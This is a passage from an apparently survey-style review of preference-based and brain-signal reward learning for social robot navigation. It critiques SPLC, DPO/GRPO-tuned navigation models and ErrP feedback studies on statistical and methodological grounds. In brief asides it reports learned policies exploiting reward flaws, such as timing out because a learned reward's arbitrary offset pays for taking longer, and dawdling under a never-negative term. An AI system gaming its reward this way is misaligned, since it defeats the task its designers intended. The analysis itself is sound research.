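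The human labels alone did not cause the timeouts, since the same reward led to none with IQL or CQL. The robot did not copy them from the recordings either, where only 0.2% of runs timed out. One possible cause is that the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, which can give the robot a higher total reward for taking longer. Some algorithms may be better than others at learning to exploit this.

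SPLC with TD3-BC had 37 collisions, two more than with the human-label reward, but only 10 timeouts. In this room, the robot could therefore be about equally safe while reaching the goal more often. A plausible reason is that nearly every rule-written label compares progress, so a segment in which the robot stands still loses to almost any segment in which it moves towards the goal.

#### One run among real people

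Chen, Fu and colleagues also tested the IQL policy on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot. A laser scanner and a leg-detection program estimated where people were and how fast they were walking, and a laptop turned these estimates into commands. The robot reached its target without hitting any of five pedestrians, so the policy can run on real sensor data as well as in a simulator with perfect positions. But this was a single demonstration with no other policy for comparison, so it isn't enough to estimate a success rate or to show that SPLC's labels made a difference. Chen, Fu and colleagues list more systematic real-world experiments as future work.

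### How fair the comparison with human labels is

Chen, Fu and colleagues conclude that annotators' subjectivity biased the human-label reward and lowered its success rate, but this reward did clearly worse than the hand-written one only with TD3-BC. With IQL, it led to one fewer success in 500 runs, which is too small a difference to be evidence of bias. With CQL, it more than doubled the success rate.

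It is unclear where these human labels came from. The only source cited for them is NaviSTAR, for which Wang and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons in a different simulator. There, pedestrians started on a circle with a radius of 8 metres instead of 4, and the robot could move in any direction without turning first. If Chen, Fu and colleagues reused those labels, the reward model had to score behaviour with a different crowd and robot from those in its training data. If they collected new labels, the number of annotators and their instructions would matter, but neither is known.

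The reward models may have differed as well as the labels. NaviSTAR adds up the rewards of all steps with equal weight, and Kim and colleagues found that this older approach works poorly with human labels. In tests with simulated robots learning to walk or hop, where a score of 100 matches an expert policy, the average score with a simple network of this kind fell from 79.6 with scripted labels to 62.4 with human ones, while the score with the preference transformer rose from 80.1 to 83.7. If the human-label baseline kept NaviSTAR's reward model, part of SPLC's lead may come from the transformer. Training the same transformer on human labels for the same 2,000 pairs would show whether it does.

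Other results also suggest that policies trained on human labels need not be much worse than those trained on scripted ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones over seven simulated tasks. Most of the difference comes from two walking tasks, and scores on the four robot-arm tasks were nearly equal. Comparisons like these tend to favour scripted labels. Kim and colleagues, for example, generated the scripted labels from the same task reward they used to score the final policy.

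The corrupted-label baseline uses a method by Heo and colleagues (2025), which creates extra training examples by mixing labelled pairs, according to *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025). For example, mixing a pair labelled 1 with a pair labelled 0 in proportions of 80 to 20 gives an example labelled 0.8. This reduces the influence of a single wrong label on the reward model. The baseline did better than the human-label reward with CQL and TD3-BC but slightly worse with IQL. If both used the same labels, the better results are some evidence that the labels contained errors.

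### Whether these are human preferences at all

Researchers have long used programs in place of annotators to test their algorithms. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered relying on real people for this prohibitively slow, but thought it unrealistic to simulate people who never make mistakes, so they built simulated teachers that are irrational in various ways. The practice is still common. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only synthetic labels, which always favour the segment with the higher total reward. In such tests, the program substitutes for the people who will eventually give the labels. In SPLC, people are not meant to take over the labelling, so the rule itself defines good behaviour.

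Part of the argument for using a rule is that it saves labor, but the saving is modest at 2,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues needed one to two hours to label 1,000 pairs of three-second clips, so one person could probably label 2,000 in an afternoon. The rule's main advantage is that it could label millions of pairs, or start again in seconds after someone changes the robot.

The argument from annotator bias has better support, since people do disagree with one another and with themselves. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of rated robot trajectories that included control questions, some of them asked twice. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, the researchers kept only 22, dropping the others because their repeated answers did not match or because they differed too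 much from the group. People who differ from the group may be careless, but they may also hold an honest minority view about robots.

A fixed rule removes this variation without establishing who was right. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps it by training several reward models at once and combining them differently for each trajectory, so that conflicting preferences don't have to be averaged into one. The paper also points out that synthetic labels can conflict. SPLC's labels do so in a small way. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, with equal risk, the labels require a score difference of 0.85 between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, which no set of scores can satisfy.

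The strongest objection to SPLC is that its labels still depend on the engineers' priorities. Preference learning was supposed to spare engineers from deciding how many metres of progress offset a close pass. In SPLC they still choose the order of the criteria, the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and the distance that counts as too close. These choices act as weights, like those in a hand-written reward, though an order is easier to choose and defend than a formula. SPLC adds a way to spread a judgement about 15 steps over the individual steps. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe the hand-written reward as local and sparse, so SPLC may have performed better because its reward gives feedback at every step, whatever its values are. The right comparison would be a hand-written reward that gives frequent feedback on the same three criteria.

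Human labels can also reflect engineers' priorities. Kim and colleagues wrote instructions for their labellers, who were the researchers themselves. In the maze, labellers were to look first for a robot that reached the goal quickly without wandering or falling. They were to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal, and to break near-ties by distance travelled. These instructions are almost as explicit as SPLC's rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and tests whether people can be trained to judge by a formula that the designers chose. People learned to compare segments by a given statistic, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs. When the statistic was regret, roughly how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour, rewards learned from their labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than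 rewards learned from a control group's labels.

Still, a person with instructions can notice things that a program cannot. In one of Kim and colleagues' pairs, the scripted teacher chose the segment where the robot ended closer to the goal, but a human chose the other because the first robot was lying on its back. Similarly, SPLC's rule would label the segment with more progress as better even if the robot drove between two people in conversation, provided it touched neither. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues give examples in which the right behaviour depends on the errand. A robot must enter someone's personal space to hand them an object, and passing bystanders at speed is more acceptable when it is carrying urgent medical equipment than when it is returning to recharge. SPLC could include such cases only if someone anticipated them and the recordings contained the necessary information.

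People have little chance to show this advantage in the room with six pedestrians. The pedestrians are moving discs that don't talk, carry anything or wait for a friend, so almost everything worth noticing about them is in their positions and speeds. A rule that does well in this room could still be a poor substitute for human judgement in a hospital corridor.

The test results have a similar limitation. A run succeeds if it reaches the goal in time without a collision, which is very close to what SPLC's first two criteria reward. The results include no measure of comfort or distance from people, although Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that SPLC captures social norms better than the alternatives. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such measures separately, including the time spent inside people's personal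 zones and the smallest distance to a person. It calculates them only over successful runs so collisions and timeouts don't distort them.

For *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people and had 70 participants rate animations of them for qualities such as friendliness and foresight. They tried all 2,047 combinations of 11 numerical measures, including time to goal and average distance to the nearest person, to find those that grouped the runs as the ratings did. The measures captured some of what people judged but missed important subjective factors. SPLC's rule uses three measures of the same kind, so it probably misses some of these factors too.

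It would be easy to measure how much the rule misses by having people label a few hundred of SPLC's pairs and counting how often they agree with it. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for their own tasks and found considerable disagreement between human and scripted labels on every task.

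## Preference tuning of large navigation models

Large navigation models first learn by imitation, often from millions of recorded or simulated examples. Many start from a vision-language model, which already connects images with text. Imitation gives them broad skills but teaches them to favour whatever the demonstrators did most often. CHOP-RFT addressed this by tuning pretrained policies against a learned reward. Since late 2025, several other groups have tuned navigation models with two methods used to train language models, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like SPLC, these systems mostly use a formula to judge behaviour, which raises the same doubt about whether automatic judgements reflect human preferences.

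### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected, and needs no separate reward model. When tuning combines a reward r with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight β for leaving the frozen reference policy, the best policy π satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

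where x is the question (here with a camera image), y is an answer, and C(x) is the same for every answer to that question. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so C(x) cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

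where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With β = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train a language model on mathematics, has the model produce several outputs for the same input. A judge scores each one, and training makes the above-average outputs more likely. If output j has score R_j, its advantage is

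$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose a model proposes four paths past a person, with these invented scores. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.32.

| Path | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| Slight detour | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Waiting | 0.3 | −0.63 |
| Straight on | 0.1 | −1.26 |

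Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_j A_j,\; \text{clip}(\rho_j, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_j\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρ_j is the output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function keeps ρ_j within ε of 1, and the last term is the same Kullback-Leibler penalty as before. With ε = 0.2, making the wide detour 10% more likely raises its first term from 1.26 to 1.39. A 20% increase raises the term to 1.52, and a larger increase in the same update raises it no further.

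Adding a constant to every score in a group does not change the advantages, so the arbitrary offsets between images that complicate HALO's reward do no harm here. But the advantages also do not reflect how far apart the scores are or how good the paths are overall. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 would produce the same advantages as those in the table, although the four paths are almost equally good. If all four paths hit someone, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage.

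*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *RANGER* (Pang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to models that generate a path by gradually turning random noise into waypoints. This process is normally deterministic after the model draws the initial noise, so there is no probability to use in ρ_j. Both groups therefore add fresh noise at each stage during training, which gives every stage an easily calculated probability.

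### Scores for written advice

*E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to tune a small vision-language model that answers questions such as "What should the robot do?" People wrote the chosen answers. The researchers made each rejected answer by changing facts in the chosen one, such as replacing an instruction to stop with one to continue straight, so nobody compared two answers. The loss in the paper omits the reference model, so as printed it does not keep the tuned model close to the original.

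The dataset has 325 images, derived from SCAND and from recordings of people walking, and Xiao and colleagues kept 60 of them for testing. The recommended action exactly matched the annotated one in 26 of the 60 test images before DPO and in 33 afterwards. GPT-4o, with no training on this task, matched in 27. How convincing the improvement after DPO is depends on how many answers got worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation if seven improved and none got worse, but a plausible one if 14 improved and seven got worse. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, rose from 0.604 to 0.688, so the wording also moved closer to the annotators'.

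Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) had earlier compared DPO with GRPO on the same dataset in *SocialNav-MoE*, also with 60 test images. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of input to one of four specialised sub-networks. For GRPO, the model gave eight answers per question, and BERTScore was used to score each one by its similarity to the annotated answer. They also tried GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates ρ for a whole answer instead of word by word.

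On the test images, BERTScore was 0.476 without this tuning, 0.472 with DPO, 0.483 with GRPO and 0.506 with GSPO. The comparison favours GRPO and GSPO because their training reward used BERTScore. GSPO also scored highest on a similarity measure that was not part of the reward, with 0.671 compared with 0.642 without tuning. These differences are small for a test of 60 images, and similar wording is a doubtful measure of a good decision. "Turn slightly left" and "turn slightly right" differ by one word, but the first would turn the robot towards a person standing on its left. Kawabata and colleagues also show images where the model and the annotator disagreed but both answers were socially acceptable.

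Neither study measured collisions or whether robots reached their goals, and exact matching scores a cautious error the same as a dangerous one. If the annotator wrote that the robot should turn left slowly, "stop" and "speed up" are equally wrong. In one of E-SocialNav's failures, the model recommended stopping where the annotator wanted a slow left turn.

### What closed-loop tests add

In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out its own commands, so each command affects the next image. If it turns too late to avoid a person, the person appears closer in the next image and the robot has less room to recover. In tests of text or single steps, the next image comes from the dataset whatever the model answered, so mistakes cannot build up.

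The results for RANGER show that the two kinds of test can rank methods differently. Pang and colleagues first checked single predicted paths against the recorded movements of pedestrians. In encounters with oncoming people, a simpler tuning method called reward weighting had the lowest collision rate, at 11.4% of paths compared with 11.9% for RANGER. They then ran the policies through 100 such encounters in closed-loop simulation. The robot's closest distance to people averaged 0.56 metres with reward weighting and 0.93 metres with RANGER.

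Guo and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Hong, Hwang and colleagues (*Seeing Beyond the Next Step*, 2026) all ran closed-loop tests in simulation. The table shows results before and after tuning, except for Hong and colleagues' world-model method, where "before" means a version without world models.

| System | Test runs | Success | Collisions | Smallest distance to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
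| SocialNav | 180 | 84.4% to 86.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| World-model method | 3 in each of 5 scenarios | 37.3% to 77.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| RANGER | 600 | 57.5% to 63.3% | 25.0% to 14.7% | 1.37 m to 1.50 m |

The success rates are not comparable because their collision limits differ. A SocialNav run counts as a success if the robot gets within 3 metres of the goal with no more than two collisions. The world-model method allows no collisions in a successful run, and RANGER allows none with pedestrians.

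### Staying on the pavement

SocialNav combines a vision-language model with a network that generates the next five waypoints. Guo and colleagues trained it on 7 million samples, then applied GRPO with a hand-written formula as the judge. The main term rewards clearance from ground where pedestrians should not walk, such as lawns and car lanes:

$$R_{\text{social}} = 2\,\sigma\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{expert}}}{0.5}\right)$$

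where d is the path's average distance in metres from such ground and d_expert is the same figure for an expert path. Matching the expert earns 1 point, and an extra half metre of clearance earns 1.46. The "expert" is a planning program that follows walkways drawn by hand. The other terms reward similarity to the expert's path, even steps and progress. None of them measures distance to people.

The tests covered 20 routes in each of nine simulated places, including parks, streets and offices. Tuning raised successes from 152 to 155, which could easily be chance. The share of distance travelled on permitted ground rose from 78.2% to 82.5%. Failed runs count as zero in that measure, so it partly reflects the success rate; within successful runs, the share rose from about 93% to 96%. Success weighted by path length (SPL) fell from 79.4% to 77.4% even though slightly more runs succeeded. Guo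 and colleagues explain that keeping to walkways often means taking a less direct route.

They also tuned a version without the clearance term. Its success rate was similar, at 84.7%, but only 61.4% of the distance it traveled was on permitted ground, down from 78.2% before tuning. GRPO can evidently undo good behavior that a model learned by imitation if the formula does not reward it.

On a real four-legged robot, SocialNav succeeded in 51 of 60 trials across a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall. CityWalker, the best of the earlier models tested, succeeded in 37. These trials did not include SocialNav before GRPO tuning, so they are evidence for the system as a whole but do not isolate the effect of tuning. In simulation, SocialNav led CityWalker by 38 percentage points, of which tuning accounted for less than two.

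### Scoring predicted consequences

Hong and colleagues used GRPO to teach a policy to anticipate when a path that is clear now will lead into someone's way seconds later. The policy controls simulated pedestrians, and at each decision it chooses one of 100 short movements that the researchers derived from recordings of people walking.

During tuning, a program scores ten of these movements, made up of the five that the policy currently favours and five random others. It adds points for progress and for staying on suitable ground, and subtracts them for abrupt changes, present risk to people nearby and predicted risk. Two parts of the score depend on world models, which are networks that predict the outcome of an action. One model predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move, and the other what kind of ground will lie ahead.

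With both world models, agents reached their goals without a collision 77.4% of the time, compared with 37.3% without them. Time spent in unsuitable places such as roads fell from 19.5% to 4.0%. Predicting movement seems to have mattered more for success than predicting the ground, since average success fell to 45.9% when only the movement model was removed and to 56.8% when only the ground model was removed.

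Hong and colleagues' comparison does not cleanly show the model before and after tuning. They treat the version without world models as evidence of what imitation alone can do, but removing those models would still leave a judge that scores progress, smoothness and present risk. Their distance measure runs from an agent to the centre of its own group, with smaller values counted as better, so it does not show how much room agents leave strangers.

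The tuned policy no longer needs the world models. It takes 65 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.2 seconds for a planner that runs both models for each decision. The planner's success rate was only slightly higher, at 80.6%.

Twenty people then rated videos of the agents from 1 to 7 for motion quality, naturalness and smoothness, without knowing which method they were watching. The tuned policy averaged 4.94, and the best of three other crowd-simulation methods averaged 3.54. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not for smoothness when the tuned policy was compared with the best other method. People therefore found the tuned policy's motion more human-like, but they only watched videos and did not walk near the agent. They also did not rate the policy before tuning, and Hong and colleagues have not tested the tuned policy on a real robot.

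### Courtesies the model rarely tries

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. If none of the sampled paths slows down for someone crossing, training never rewards yielding. RANGER therefore steers the sampling towards four skills: avoiding oncoming people, yielding, merging with a stream of pedestrians and going around groups.

For each skill, Pang and colleagues wrote a formula that gives a low value when a path shows the desired behaviour. The formula for yielding, for example, compares the robot's speed with a reference that waits and then moves on. Its gradient shows how to steer a half-generated path towards that reference. A hand-written reward then scores 16 of these steered paths, and GRPO trains the policy to produce the better ones without steering. In a test of the sampling alone, steering raised the average reward for yielding from −8.76 to −7.07. Both formulas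 use pedestrians' future positions, which are available only in simulation, whereas the finished policy receives only camera images, depth and a goal.

The closed-loop tests took place in a simulated warehouse, hospital and office, with 200 runs in each. The published rates give these totals:

| Outcome in 600 runs | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 345 | 380 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 150 | 88 |
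| Neither | 105 | 132 |

Tuning made the robot much safer and somewhat more likely to reach its goal. It prevented 62 collisions but added only 35 arrivals, because more runs ended in neither. Nearly all of these extra failures occurred in the hospital and the office, which were more crowded than the warehouse, so the robot may have become more hesitant around people. The drop in collisions is far too large to be chance, but the increases in arrivals and in runs that ended in neither are borderline significant.

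Most of the safety gain came from GRPO and the reward rather than the steering. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward had a collision rate of 15.7%, one percentage point above RANGER's, and a success rate of 60.0%. Steering helped more with efficiency. SPL fell from 53.2% to 47.3% with ordinary GRPO but rose to 56.3% with RANGER.

In the same tests, iPlanner, an earlier planner, stayed further from people than RANGER did, with a minimum distance averaging 1.73 metres, but reached the goal in only 34.0% of runs.

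Like SPLC's rule, RANGER's reward depends on priorities that engineers chose. It includes a term for going around a group in conversation, with a margin of 0.65 metres. The reward for yielding has separate weights for timing (2), moving when the robot should wait (12) and setting off again at the wrong speed (6).

Pang and colleagues also ran RANGER and X-NavDP, another tuned model, on a real wheeled robot. In matched encounters, RANGER went around a group of people and gave way at a doorway, while X-NavDP drove through the group and did not give way. These examples show that the skills can carry over from simulation to a real robot, but not how reliably they do so.

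## Brain signals as feedback on the robot's actions

A person watching a robot can object to actions that no rule forbids. Measuring the error-related potential (ErrP), a brain signal, captures part of that judgement without a rating or a button press. In principle, a robot could get human feedback on every action from someone who is only watching.

Researchers have used the signal as a reward during training, as a guide for the robot's early exploration, and as a trigger for correcting the robot while it drives. The field is small. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies, all done in laboratories, that met its criteria in an October 2025 search of four databases. Only three involved navigation, so some of the evidence has to come from studies of robot arms.

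### From scalp voltage to a label

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the tiny voltages that brain activity produces. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical response to an error: the voltage over the front and middle of the head dips after about 200 milliseconds, rises at about 300 and dips again at about 400. This pattern is easy to see in an average over many errors. But a robot needs feedback on each action, and in a single recording other brain activity, blinks and jaw movements can easily hide the pattern.

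A decoder, usually a small neural network, has to find the pattern in the brain signals. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, trained one for each person. They recorded from 64 electrodes while the person watched a robot act at random, kept frequencies between 1 and 40 hertz, and extracted the 0.8 seconds after each action. At 128 samples per second, that makes about 6,500 numbers per action. Calibration provided only about 600 actions per person, so the network had far more inputs than examples and could easily fit noise instead of a real pattern. Its accuracy on actions not used in training ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on the person.

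Better electrodes help to some extent. In their first experiment, Vukelić and colleagues compared electrodes that need conductive gel with dry ones, which are much quicker to put on. They measured the decoder's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen error as more error-like than a randomly chosen correct action (0.5 is chance). The AUC averaged 0.91 with gel, whether they used 64 electrodes or 16, and 0.84 with 20 dry electrodes. Nine people wore the gel electrodes and seven others wore the dry ones, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. When three new people used the dry system in a second experiment, their AUCs were only 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53.

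### A thousand noisy labels

Akinola and colleagues then used their decoders to guide a simulated Husky, the wheeled robot later used to test HALO. The robot had to cross an 11 by 12 metre area with several obstacles. At each step it could move forward 0.3 metres or turn 30 degrees left or right, and the best route took 17 to 19 steps. The goal stayed fixed and the starting point varied only within a 20-centimetre square, because 1,000 labels were too few to learn a task with a changing goal.

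After calibration, the person watched the robot for another 25 minutes while the decoder labelled each action as correct or wrong. A small network learned from these 1,000 labels to predict F(s, a), the probability that action a in state s would get a positive label. The feedback policy simply picks the action with the highest prediction:

$$\pi_{HF}(s) = \arg\max_a F(s, a)$$

In the last stage, the person is no longer involved, and the robot learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from a sparse reward: 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting an obstacle and −1 for any other step. At first, the feedback policy controls the robot in 80% of the runs, and that share falls linearly to zero by the middle of training. The feedback policy only has to reach the goal often enough for the robot to discover the reward of 100, after which the robot can improve on that policy.

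Such poor labels can be useful because the network combines many of them. Suppose it has 25 labels for the same action in similar situations, and the decoder's mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 69% of the time if each label is 55% accurate, 85% if each is 60% accurate, and 98% if each is 70% accurate. Real mistakes are probably not fully independent, and more labels do not cancel out a bias they share. For example, *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Wang, Chen and Lin, found that the brain response shrank over the first four of a series of consecutive errors, perhaps because people had stopped being surprised.

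Akinola and colleagues ran simulations in which a program gave feedback of known accuracy, and their results roughly agree with this arithmetic. When the feedback was at least 60% accurate, the robot learned about as well as it did with a richer hand-written reward that also penalized distance from the goal and facing the wrong way. It failed to learn the task from the sparse reward alone.

Seven people then provided real brain signals. Signals from five of them, decoded with 60% to 67% accuracy, produced feedback policies that helped the robot learn, but those from the other two, decoded with 56% and 57% accuracy, did not. These accuracy estimates are too imprecise to establish a sharp threshold at 60%. Each decoder's test session lasted five minutes, enough for at most 200 actions, and an accuracy of 57% over 200 actions has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 64%.

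#### What the signal marked

In the final stage, the simulator detected every contact by itself and supplied the collision penalty, so these results do not show that brain signals made the robot safer. The signals contributed to safety only indirectly, by helping the robot find routes that reached the goal.

To calibrate the decoder, Akinola and colleagues computed the shortest path to the goal and labelled every departure from it an error, whether or not it was dangerous. Driving into a pillar was an error, but so was giving the pillar an extra half metre of room. A decoder trained this way learns to recognise the watcher's response to a suboptimal move, whatever was wrong with the move. If the decoder worked perfectly and the watcher judged by the same standard, the robot would learn to cut corners as closely as the geometry allows.

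Akinola and colleagues report success weighted by path length (SPL) but not collision counts, so, as with HALO, the failed runs could have been crashes or timeouts.

### Brain signals and key presses compared

Vukelić and colleagues compared feedback read from the brain with the same feedback given by pressing a key for each action. They used the three stages of Akinola and colleagues with a different learning algorithm. The robot, a simulated arm, had to carry a block around a wall to a target. Three people gave feedback through dry electrodes and three others through a keyboard, with 1,000 labels each. The researchers also trained the robot on the keyboard answers after flipping 30% of them at random, to imitate a decoder with 70% accuracy.

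| Feedback | Final SPL for each person | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signals | 0.587, 0.332, 0.603 | 0.507 |
| Keyboard | 0.653, 0.618, 0.628 | 0.633 |
| Keyboard, 30% of answers flipped | 0.691, 0.475, 0.674 | 0.613 |
| None, sparse reward only | 0.228 | – |

Results for two of the three people with electrodes were close to the keyboard group's. Vukelić and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback perform comparably, but three people per group are too few to establish that. The robot learned earlier with accurate keyboard answers, although it took long routes at first.

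Decoder accuracy had no clear effect on the final result. The person with the worst decoder (AUC 0.53) had the highest SPL of the three. In the keyboard group, the robot did better with flipped answers than with accurate ones for two of the three people. One reason may be that the feedback only guides early training, and the robot's own experience later corrects for wrong feedback. The AUCs are also imprecise, since each comes from a test set of about 60 movements.

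Before each movement, a green arrow showed participants the direction of the shortest path, and they judged whether the arm followed it. They did not need an opinion of their own. The experiment therefore tests how well brain signals convey a person's judgment to a robot, but the program that drew the arrow already had the right answer. For learning human preferences, the interesting cases are those where the person and the program disagree.

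### Brain signals as a reward

A more direct method adds the decoder's output to the reward throughout training. Because the robot never learns without the decoder, persistent decoding errors can distort its final behaviour. Achanccaray and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot learned the meaning of hand gestures with ErrPs as its reward. The decoder's accuracy correlated with how well the robot learned, with coefficients of roughly 0.9.

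Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used brain signals as feedback for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and place it at a goal without hitting the groceries in between. It received a sparse reward for success, penalties for collisions, and a weighted reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error.

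The researchers replayed EEG from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot; nobody watched this arm. They do not explain how they matched the recordings to the arm's actions. If a program chose recordings of errors whenever the arm made a mistake, the reward was a hand-written rule for judging the arm's actions, with realistic noise added.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs with brain signals, compared with 0% under the sparse reward and 54% under a dense hand-written reward that also scored closeness to an ideal path. The brain signals were therefore informative enough for the arm to learn. Path efficiency, the length of the ideal path divided by that of the actual one, was 0.59 with brain signals and 0.74 with the dense reward. Kim, Shin and Lee argue that longer paths are expected because the goal was to follow people's preferences, such as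 keeping clear of objects. But the people in the dataset never saw the arm pass a cereal box, so their recordings cannot contain a preference about how closely it should pass.

#### Changing the weight

In November 2025 Kim, Shin and Jang, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counts. They also changed the formula to

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

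where r_env is the sparse reward, including the collision penalties, and α is the weight. The earlier term, 1 − p, was never negative, so it gave the arm a reason to dawdle. Under the new formula, a decoder that has no idea, with p at 0.5, adds nothing.

The task was again a simulated arm moving an object among obstacles, with replayed EEG from the same 12 people.

| Weight α | Success | Mean collisions | Path efficiency |
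|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 | 0.73 |

A weight of 0.3 gave the most successes and slightly fewer collisions than the sparse reward. At 0.5, the arm collided least but succeeded less often than with no brain signal. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that strong feedback made the arm overly cautious, which would be the same conflict between safety and reaching the goal that appears in crowds.

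The collision figures are too noisy to support much of this. Their standard deviations lie between 9 and 16, many times larger than the differences between settings. Reliably distinguishing 1.86 from 2.54 would take more than 2,500 independent runs per setting, and the paper does not give the number of runs. The figures also rose at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

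The best weight has to be found separately for each system, so 0.3 is not a general recommendation. In the study by Kim, Shin and Lee, which used a different formula and length of training, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best returns.

### Correcting the robot as it drives

Both earlier approaches use the brain signal only during training. Wang, Chen and Lin instead gave it to the trained policy as a live input, an arrangement called shared autonomy. Their robot searches an 11 by 11 grid for a target it can detect only in its own cell or a neighbouring one. The person watching sees the whole grid, so their brain responds when the robot moves away from the target.

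A robot that reversed at every decoded error would often turn back from the right route. The researchers therefore used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and can wait for several error signals before it changes direction. They trained it on simulated signals that were wrong at a fixed rate. When the test signals were 70% accurate, a network trained on signals that were 75% accurate needed about 27 steps to find the target, while one trained on perfect signals needed about 40. When the test signals were perfect, the network trained on noisy signals needed only about two more steps than the one trained on perfect signals.

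Sixteen people took part in the experiment with real EEG, but only seven completed the live test. Seven were excluded because their decoders were less than 70% accurate, and in simulation the signal had hardly helped below that level. The other two dropped out because of battery trouble.

| | Open grid | Grid with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 60 steps, no brain signal (simulated) | 79.7% | 69.4% |
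| Success within 60 steps, real users | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Reduction in steps, successful runs | 12.4% | 8.4% |

In their abstract, Wang, Chen and Lin report a 14.9% gain with real users, which is higher than either reduction in the detailed results. The comparison is also indirect, because the baseline comes from thousands of simulated runs with random positions, whereas each user completed the same 19 searches per grid. On the grid with obstacles, the users' decoders averaged only 69.2% accuracy, yet the users did better than the simulation with 70% accurate signals, which succeeded in 76.7% of runs. Perhaps those 19 searches were easier than average. Running the robot on them without brain signals would show whether they were.

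The result is about efficiency. The robot could not enter a cell with an obstacle, so the experiment has no collisions to count.

#### A wheelchair and obstacles its sensors miss

*Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2025) addresses safety more directly. A smart wheelchair's sensors can miss a hole in the floor that its user sees. The user's ErrP could then prompt the wheelchair to avoid the hole. An earlier paper from the same group, *A human-in-the-loop approach for enhancing mobile robot navigation* (Ferracuti, Freddi and colleagues, 2022), explains how this feedback can change the route. The system adds a virtual obstacle to the robot's map, and the planner steers around it. This works only if the virtual obstacle is close to the real one. An ErrP shows that something is wrong but not where, so the system has to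 estimate the position by other means.

In the 2025 study, ten people watched 200 four-second videos filmed from the front of a simulated wheelchair. The wheelchair hit an obstacle in 20% of them. An arrow showed which way the wheelchair should turn, and participants pressed a key when they expected it to get past the obstacle. The researchers aligned the EEG to the key presses and decoded it afterwards. They compared this approach with an active method, in which people stare at one of several flickering squares to choose a command.

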